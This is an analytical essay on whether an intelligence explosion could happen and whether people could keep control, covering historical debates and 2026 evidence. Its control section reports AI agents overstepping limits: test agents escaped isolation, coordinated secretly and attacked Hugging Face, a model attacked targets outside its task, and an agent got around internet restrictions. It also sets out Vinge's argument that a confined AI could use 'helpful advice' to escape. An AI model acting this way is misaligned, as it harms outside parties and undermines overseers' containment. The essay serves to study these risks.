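He calculated when the infinity point would come for three budgets. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, and the infinity point comes after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth after 21.51. (Solving the equation exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.) Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Under the equation, once the community is 100 times its original size, the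 infinity point is only about six weeks away.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but only 100 million dollars after forty years of falling prices. Someone who spent ten million dollars a year at that point would be on the 11-year path.

He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid somewhere before it. He still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years was very likely. To illustrate such growth, he listed the main novelties of the previous century, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission and computers, and asked his readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

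Solomonoff was mainly unsure whether computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He didn't discuss another assumption in the second equation, which is that a researcher late in the process cuts costs by the same percentage as one at the start, even though the easier improvements have all been made by then.

In an afterthought, he wrote that his estimate of the cost of hardware equivalent to a brain might be three to ten times too low. But he had probably overestimated how much machinery it would take to equal the community, because scientists share ideas through speech, which carries limited information, while the parts of one large machine would have full access to each other.

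### Infinity in four years

Yudkowsky reached a similar result without calculus. Hanson had objected on the Extropians list in November 1996 that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer to do it. Yudkowsky replied that computer power doubles every two years, so if the researchers run on the computers, it doubles every two subjective years. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". He thought this growth would exceed any increase in the difficulty of a task, however steep.

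Hanson answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl, objected that computing was already in a "saturation zone", since the speed at which processors could get data from memory was hardly rising.

Yudkowsky wrote a longer version as an essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, which he announced that same week (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). Two years later, Hanson quoted it to the list as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible course of events, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly human abilities (Finney, Hanson and colleagues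 1998).

He also called the illustration pessimistic, because it covered only speed and left out better thinking, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He thought that with computers equal to a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a smarter-than-human intelligence running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. His main evidence for the five-year estimate was his own confidence that he could do it, so Hanson had nothing to examine.

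### When each doubling needs more research

Hanson's 1996 objection can be added to Yudkowsky's series as one extra number, although neither man wrote it out this way. If each doubling of speed needs r times as much research as the last, and the researchers are also twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling (n = 0) takes two years, doubling n takes 2(r/2)^n years.

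| r | First three doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 7.5 years | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Ordinary exponential growth |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1 | 67 years | Growth keeps slowing but never stops |

Yudkowsky's claim that the loop speeds up faster than any task gets harder is therefore wrong, because it fails when r is 2 or more. But rising difficulty alone does not establish Hanson's case. At r = 1.5, each doubling is 50% harder than the last, yet the whole series of doublings still ends in eight years. If one adds rising difficulty to Solomonoff's second equation, the threshold is the same, and the infinity point disappears when r reaches 2.

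In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson explained why he expected diminishing returns. He argued that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, whereas those who imagine an engineer repeatedly making himself one per cent smarter usually assume that each step is equally hard. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but the rise had not sped up. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the design work had also become harder.

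Leitl had already answered part of this in 1996. In *What is Intelligence?*, Hanson (1996) gave research that feeds back into education as a precedent for the loop that had not led to an explosion. Leitl replied that individual intelligence had stayed almost constant and only cooperation had improved, whereas AI systems could increase both their number and their intelligence within weeks or months. This reply weakens the examples of schools and factories, because a student who learns more still has the same brain.

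In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan objected to Yudkowsky's description of chip engineers as "constant, unenhanced minds". He argued that they used each generation of chips to design the next, so part of the loop in which machines design better machines was already running, and it had produced exponential growth. He saw no reason why the next step should be explosive. One possible reason is that the engineers still worked at human speed, whereas in a full loop they would speed up too.

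In the 1998 exchange, Hanson also pointed out that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware, and he asked whether anyone had figures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, later provided good ones. It found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This works out at an r of about 1.15 over roughly twenty-one doublings.

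This number rules out r = 1, on which Yudkowsky and Solomonoff relied, but it is far below 2. If it applied to machine researchers, Yudkowsky's series would still end, after 4.7 years instead of four. Hanson took it as evidence against an explosion that the number of engineers rose while the doubling time stayed roughly the same, but that pattern is expected at any r slightly above 1. The figure is hard to apply to machine researchers mainly because chip research also needs factories and laboratories, which do not speed up when the researchers think faster.

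Estimates for AI software are much less certain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought considered a range of 0.4 to 3.6 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research. In the terms used here, r is between about 1.2 and 5.7, with their central guess near 1.8. This range includes both a runaway and a slowdown.

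Some of the disagreement is about how to measure progress. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that computer chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while the hardware and the algorithms both improved exponentially, and treats this as evidence against Good. But the chess scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points higher should win 64 per cent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 1.8. Measured in odds, the same programs improved exponentially. A straight line on such a scale cannot settle whether returns diminish unless we know how much a rating point helps in building the next program.

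Vinge had a similar worry, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. The effectiveness of the best possible software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so doubling the effectiveness would mean squaring the power. He didn't claim that this was true, and when he ranked the possible outcomes in September 1998, he put a very fast takeoff first and a failure to get beyond "software engineering" second. He thought one sign of getting beyond it would be developers giving up fully specified programs for methods closer to biology, whose results they could not predict in detail. Training neural networks is such a method, and it has been the main one in AI for more than a decade.

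### Money, experiments and slow institutions

Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that machines would reach the human level, but he doubted that they would then quickly become much more intelligent. Speeding up such a machine would give weak superhumanity, meaning a human-level mind that runs faster, and a community of people can already divide up a problem that one fast mind would solve alone. Human-level minds had also been studying cognition for a long time without making themselves any smarter, and he saw no reason why artificial ones should do better. He thought the step to much higher intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

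His other argument was that a superintelligence would have to work in the same world as everyone else. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity, because firms first had to reorganise their work around them. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which a few superintelligences would barely change the overall pace of progress and a large number would speed it up without making the curve vertical.

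Vinge agreed that a slow transition would be much safer, and hoped for one, but expected a fast one. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would gain a similar advantage over humans. He also doubted that superhuman minds would depend on the existing economy for long, since they could soon have their own infrastructure.

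Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could use them, so that some people would push ahead while others hung back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth.

Suppose we add More's brake to Yudkowsky's series, so that each doubling also includes six months of experiments and construction that faster thinking cannot shorten. With r = 1, the doublings then take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and so on, approaching six months. Computing power no longer becomes infinite, but it eventually grows about a thousandfold every five years. This brake therefore removes the singularity in the mathematical sense without making the change slow. More's gentle surge would require the fixed part to last several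 years, or r to be high.

Yudkowsky's later paper uses an example from nuclear physics to show how much the slow steps matter. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 others. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came out late, without which it would have died down. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same multiplication factor on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used this as an illustration, not a proof, to separate three cases for AI: a "fizzle" in which returns fall away, a "combustion" in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy (a view he attributed to Hanson), and an explosion.

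In the intelligence explosion scenario, the machine starts with improvements that need no factories, such as rewriting its own software and buying or stealing time on other computers. By the time these gains run out, it is capable enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within three days, and use them to build its own manufacturing equipment. This is the best reply to More from those who expect an explosion, because it addresses each obstacle in turn. But it assumes that software alone can make the machine that capable. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing, and a faster thinker with the same number of chips would still have to wait for the results.

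### AI systems in AI research

When the argument took place, the only thing to measure was the help that engineers got from design software. The best-known measure today comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each system's success rate against the time the humans needed. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a given success rate, usually 50 per cent.

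*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, was about three and a half minutes. In the same paper, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. By May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

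A self-improvement loop would shorten the doubling time in this way, but so would larger budgets, and the companies were spending far more each year. Later estimates from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are nearer to four months, so the intervals do not seem to be shrinking step by step as they do in Yudkowsky's series. The figures are also inexact, and a correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks are well defined and have a clear test of success, whereas much of research consists of deciding what to try.

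Anthropic has tried to measure the loop directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than one per cent in February. This is the fastest change in any of these measures and one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

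Neither figure measures how fast the research goes. If the 26 per cent were a share of the time that the research used to take, and Claude now did that part instantly while the rest went no faster, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if people also work faster on the rest, or smaller if checking Claude's work takes up their time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, since a machine can lead a great deal of research without speeding it up much, but only the finding about pace bears on Good's argument.

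In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and people still set its research priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

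An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and stronger models have come out since. But it required agents to choose what to do and judge whether it worked, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

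People's reports of their own speed may also be unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on only some of the tasks. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is little evidence about today's tools, but programmers could easily misjudge their speed again.

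This evidence is not yet enough to estimate r. In the table above, the first doubling takes two years in every row, and the rows differ only from the second doubling onwards, when faster researchers meet harder problems. If AI has not yet doubled the pace of AI research, the loop is still in its first step, where r = 1 and r = 2.5 look the same. Estimating r would require knowing how much research, by people and machines together, went into each of several successive improvements, and separating this from the growth in computing. The best available estimates are therefore still the historical figure of 1.15 for chips and the range of 1.2 to 5.7 for software. Both are consistent with a runaway, but the software range is also consistent with a slowdown.

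Forecasters have extrapolated despite the missing data. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, a September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This forecast is about what the systems will be able to do and does not depend on r being below 2. If it is right, the later steps of the loop would be under way, which would supply the missing data.

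### Vinge's months and the observed pace

Vinge expected the change to come quickly once it began. He predicted that we would be in the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. He also mentioned a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. The measured trends are much slower. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the time horizon doubled about eight times in three years. At four months per doubling, it would complete at most half a doubling in a month or two. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours would take seven more doublings, or a little over two years.

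This does not refute Vinge, whose timeline starts only when something more intelligent than humans is driving progress. In October 2026 people were still directing AI research. They could also stop it. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer and autumn for safety reasons, which More had not listed among the things that could slow progress.

The approach has also differed from the one Vinge described. He thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers, who would protest that their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting parameters. The systems have taken over the work gradually, in parts, and the companies have published the percentages. A sudden change could still follow, but for Vinge's version to happen, the doubling time would have to fall from about four months to a few days. By these estimates, it has not yet fallen below about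 three months.

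## Whether people could keep control

What happened to people after the singularity would depend largely on whether they could still stop AI research once machines were more intelligent than they were. If so, they could choose something like the golden age, but otherwise the outcome would depend on the machines' goals.

Good saw the problem of control in 1965 but gave it only half a sentence, the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on controlling it before they had any other means of control. Vinge thought Good had captured the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

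### Confinement

Drexler was more hopeful. As Vinge summarised his position, people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced, and use the results safely. But the most elaborate container in Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) is for mindless machines. Drexler expected engineers to build assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves, and he feared that dangerous ones would escape. He proposed experimenting with them in a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. If anything tried to break in or out, sensors would set off a charge that burned the contents. Information could leave the laboratory, but devices could not, and people would build a new design outside only after a public review of its safety.

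Drexler thought simple replicators would be easy to contain, because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He expected more trouble from thieves, since stopping them would be "a game played against intelligent opponents". A superintelligence would be an intelligent opponent inside the box, and it could exploit the channel that the design leaves open for information.

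Vinge argued that confinement would not work. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. If the masters spent an eight-hour day studying one piece of advice, the prisoner would have about 900 years to prepare the next.

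The extra speed helps less than this suggests, because the prisoner learns about the masters only when they respond, and they respond at their own pace. Masters who accepted only answers they could check, such as mathematical proofs, would also be harder to fool. But they would get much less use out of the machine than someone who trusted it more.

For AI, Drexler put more weight on having machines watch other machines. He compared this to constitutional checks and balances, which make a government more reliable by dividing power among institutions. In a note to the book, he added that some AI systems could be untrustworthy as long as others were trustworthy and helped people plan precautions. This approach answers Vinge better than the sealed laboratory does, because the AI systems keeping watch could think as fast as the one they were watching, but it fails if they cooperate with that system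 against people.

In the summer of 2026, AI systems under test broke into outside computers several times. The largest case began with an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

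Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had configured these tests wrongly, so the breaches provide little evidence about whether properly configured containment would hold. The agents were also far from superintelligent, and in the published accounts they did not escape by persuading anyone to release them, so the incidents do not test Vinge's argument about the prisoner.

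They count more heavily against Drexler, who expected institutions to manage confinement competently. He pointed out that the Moon missions had lost nobody in space and that no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, and he thought people could handle advanced AI with similar care. Two of the leading companies fell well short of that standard, with systems much easier to contain than the ones he had in mind. The agents in the July attack also cooperated when they should have had no contact. Their cooperation is only weak evidence against his checks and balances, because OpenAI had not set the agents to guard one another, and he wanted the guards to differ in design.

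More capable systems may also be harder to contain. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The institute had switched off OpenAI's classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's work for dangerous hacking. These are a simple version of Drexler's machine guards, so the tests show what the model might do without its guards. A comparison of two models is also weak evidence of a trend.

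Some newer evidence also bears on "helpful advice". In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading a stranger to give money is much easier than persuading a suspicious guard to open a door. But these systems outdid experts without anything like the millionfold speed advantage in Vinge's illustration.

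Companies confine AI systems mainly for tests, so most systems have nothing to escape from. Customers want agents that can use the internet, send messages and run programs. In an August 2026 survey, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with annual revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Neither Drexler nor Vinge seems to have considered that people might build the machines without trying much to confine them.

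### Built-in rules

The alternative was to build rules into the machine, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would lead people to build the more dangerous kind. He still found the idea attractive, and imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left for other things.

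In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that rules would fail even if nobody was competing, because the meaning of the symbols in an imposed goal could change. An order to serve humans, for example, would be useless if the machine came to count robots as humans. He wanted developers to give an AI no fixed goals and to influence it only with truthful argument, so that it would work out for itself what was worth doing. This assumes there are moral truths for it to find, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if there are none.

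Developers today train their models to refuse certain requests, a much looser restriction than Asimov's laws. The results only partly support Vinge. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers has access to its full abilities. The restricted version is weaker, as he predicted, but OpenAI sells it to everyone else. Most customers have no use for the missing abilities, so a competitor gains little by offering them.

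Vinge also assumed that making a system obedient would always make it less capable. But when a system acts on a customer's behalf, obedience is part of what the customer pays for. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A more capable system that ignores its instructions may be worth less than an obedient one, at least while people can tell that it is disobeying.

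Vinge's argument is stronger for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run and alter, because users can train the refusals out of them. Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in September 2026, scores 46.3 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's general index. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58. For now, people who want a model without rules have to accept a less able one, which is the opposite of what Vinge expected. This will hold only while the companies with the best models keep them closed.

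### Competition and pauses

If people could neither confine the machines nor bind them with rules, they might still decide not to build them. Vinge thought this was hopeless. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation, he argued, brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it "merely assures that someone else" will get it first.

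Drexler agreed with him about bans and argued the point at greater length. Individuals who refuse to do dangerous research leave it to others. A ban in the democracies would let a more repressive state take the lead. A worldwide treaty would have to separate permitted from forbidden research, which is hard because ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each useful. Inspectors would also have to find software that a hacker might be writing in a basement. A country that tried to impose a ban by force would have to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons, and nobody could be sure that it would then restrain itself.

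Drexler recommended selective delay. He said the democracies should keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", since a leader who feared losing the race might panic. They should use the extra time to develop defences.

A policy change at Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates the argument from competition. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor and the newsletter *Transformer*, the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped this promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to Drexler's condition. It also means the policy no longer requires a pause in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

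Six months later the companies did stop some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use that gave them tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

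These decisions were expensive. The same week that the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion. If competitive pressure were as strong as Vinge believed, OpenAI would have released the model. It may have held back partly because another attack by its agents would have cost it even more. If so, the accidents led the company to show restraint when a promise might not have.

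But the pauses were short, and they did not stop competitors. Two weeks is about an eighth of the four months that AI time horizons have recently taken to double. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with access restricted at first. Vinge had predicted that if one party held back, others would go ahead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to address this problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg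 implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If even one leading company keeps going, the others face the choice Vinge described.

### Laws and agreements

No major government has tried to ban the development of superintelligence, so Vinge's claim that a ban would fail remains untested. Governments have passed narrower laws and made mostly voluntary agreements.

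The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by fining developers or requiring them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act also draws the kind of line that Drexler thought nobody could agree on. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The line is arbitrary, and better training methods could make a dangerous model possible below it, but developers can measure whether they have crossed it. The Commission cannot stop a company from training a model elsewhere and keeping it off the European market. The EU has also delayed other parts of the law, and its rules for high-risk uses of AI will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

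President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". These steps could make accidents rarer, but none requires a company to stop.

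The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Drexler had considered similar cooperation with the Soviet Union. He thought joint development might be easier to negotiate than arms control, because it creates projects instead of ending them and lets both sides talk in the shared language of engineering. Verifying a limit on research would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies comes closer to such inspection than anything the two governments have announced.

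Verification may be easier than Drexler expected, at least for now. His hacker in a basement could not train a leading model, since a single graphics card would need thousands of years to match the training of GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, uses about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A building that uses so much power is hard to hide, so governments that wanted to limit the largest training runs could look for the buildings and count the chips. A trained model is much harder to control, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less hardware than it took to train.

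### Power for the first owner

The argument from competition assumes that whoever gets superintelligence first will gain an enormous advantage. Sandberg questioned this in the 1998 discussion. He used the term "dominant technologies" for those that would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else, and noted that people had proposed nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and superintelligent AI as examples. Nuclear weapons had turned out not to be one, since the United States had them first but could not stop other countries from developing them.

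A technology would be dominant only if no other technology could stop it, even by simple means such as hiding or infiltration. Its owner would need enough of a lead to detect and prevent every attempt to develop a rival, and would have to be willing to use it even if desperate opponents struck back irrationally. Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to meet these conditions, because earlier research, prototypes and competing groups would exist. Developing technology also takes so many kinds of specialist that a small group could hardly get far ahead in everything. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology on its own was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size.

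The AI industry in 2026 fits this description. Several companies have models of similar ability, open-weight models are not far behind, and even OpenAI depends on chips that Nvidia designs and a Taiwanese company manufactures. But Sandberg's argument is about power between people, and having many developers does not make the machines easier to control. If many groups can build a superintelligence, no single owner is likely to rule the world, but more groups have to get the safeguards right.

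Another weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that bombs cannot design better bombs, as AI was expected to design better AI. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In Yudkowsky's series, four years is enough for the entire intelligence explosion. Drexler believed that once advanced AI existed, the leader would gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and being a day behind could be fatal.

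Whether Sandberg or Drexler is right depends on how fast the self-improvement loop runs. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is about 2.8 times as capable as a competitor six months behind, who might catch up with more money or better ideas. If ability doubled every week, a six-month lead would amount to 26 doublings, making the leader about 67 million times as capable.

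## A golden age of abundance, long life and merger with machines

The writers who hoped for a golden age mostly assumed that people would control superintelligence, or that it would be friendly anyway. Some imagined people staying much as they were and living on what the machines produced, while others wanted people to merge with the machines and share their abilities.

### Abundance from molecular machines

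Drexler gave the most detailed account of how clever designs could be built cheaply. His proposed assemblers would be able to copy themselves, so a factory would cost little more than its materials and energy. Design would then be the main expense, and in *Engines of Creation* he expected AI systems to take over much of the design work too.

The Foresight Institute's *Providing the Basics and More*, a chapter of a 1991 book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes what ordinary people would gain. The world's poorest could reach a standard of living that the richest people of 1991 would have envied. Aid agencies could give away manufacturing equipment, including equipment for making more equipment, and poor countries could skip the dirty stage of industrialisation. Household plumbing would rearrange itself when someone stuck a sink to the wall. Trains in airless tunnels would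 cross the globe in about an hour, and a ticket into orbit would cost less than a hundred dollars.

Only the passage on farming gives enough figures to check. Researchers in Arizona had found that an intensive greenhouse of 250 square metres, about the size of a tennis court, could feed one person all year round. Drexler and his co-authors allowed twice that area per person and concluded that the United States could feed itself from 3 per cent of its farmland. The arithmetic is right, since 250 million people would need 125,000 square kilometres, about 3 per cent of the roughly four million that American farms covered. But greenhouse food is cheap only if the equipment, materials and labour are cheap too, and Drexler's team relied on molecular manufacturing for that. Companies that grow vegetables indoors with ordinary technology have struggled. Bowery Farming, which grew salad under electric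 lamps, closed in 2024, and Plenty filed for bankruptcy the next year.

Many poor countries did become richer, but by industrializing, a stage that Drexler wanted them to skip. The World Bank estimates that more than two-fifths of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1990 and about a tenth in 2025. Much of the fall was in China, which built factories and burned coal.

Drexler and his co-authors did not think cheap production would settle who got the goods. They noted that people still went hungry although food production was growing faster than the population, and that Ethiopia's rulers had used famine to starve their opponents into submission. A later chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, warns that the benefits "aren't automatic" and that governments could still oppress people and fight wars. A 1987 editorial about *Engines of Creation* in the home-computing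 magazine *COMPUTE!* warned instead that if replicators could make anything for free, they "could supplant all human endeavor", much as electric light had made candlemaking fairly pointless.

### Living on what the machines produce

Moravec accepted that machines would take over all the work, and thought people could live well on the proceeds. In 1991 he wrote that robots with human senses and better reasoning could replace people in every essential task, including research and running companies. Production would move into space, where there are more resources, and the Earth would become a nature preserve that the machines paid for. "Meek humans would inherit the earth", he wrote, while the machines spread through the rest of the universe.

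In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec predicted that whole companies would exist without human employees or investors, but that humans would still help write the laws governing them. People would fill their days with social life, games and art, like comfortable retirees. In his book *Robot*, from the same year, he suggested that governments could pay for this by taxing the robot companies and spending the money on pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth.

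This arrangement works only if companies keep obeying the law and governments keep sharing the money, and the technology doesn't guarantee either. People who supply neither labour nor capital can't strike or withdraw their investment, so they would have little besides their votes to bargain with. States that rely on oil income already face a mild version of this problem. Norway has saved its oil money for the whole population, but in several other countries a small ruling group has kept most of it.

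The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described the fullest version of this future in his books about the Culture, an interstellar civilisation of about thirty trillion people. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), which the novelist Ken MacLeod posted on Usenet for him, explains how it works. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, so nobody is exploited, and human work is hard to tell apart from play. There are no laws in the usual sense. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for life to prevent a second murder. Most people live for 350 to 400 years and spend 300 of them in a body like that of someone in their mid-twenties.

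Very powerful AIs called Minds run the starships and most of the large habitats. Banks wrote that the humans aboard a ship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Minds tolerate the humans because the AIs that design Minds make them want to live and find experience rewarding. Banks admitted that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with humans, so the happy outcome depends on good design. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* points out that citizens can tell a Mind to stop monitoring their conversations and that it "appears" to comply, though they have no independent way to check.

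Banks also thought that people "hate to feel useless". Pure enjoyment would seem a little empty to them, so they take vicarious pride in the good works of Contact, the small part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations. Their altered glands, which let them get high at will, provide another safeguard, because if most people chose to spend their lives high, the rest would know that something was badly wrong with reality. Banks insisted that the Culture was only a story, but he was more open than most of the forecasters about how little humans would be needed in such a society.

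### Joining the machines

Moravec expected some people to find life on the preserve pointless, with machines explaining their discoveries to humans in baby talk. For these people he proposed uploading, or copying a mind from the brain to a computer. In his 1991 version, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates that layer. Patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with those of the real tissue and correct any differences. The program then takes over, and the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon disconnects the old body, which dies, and connects the program to a new one.

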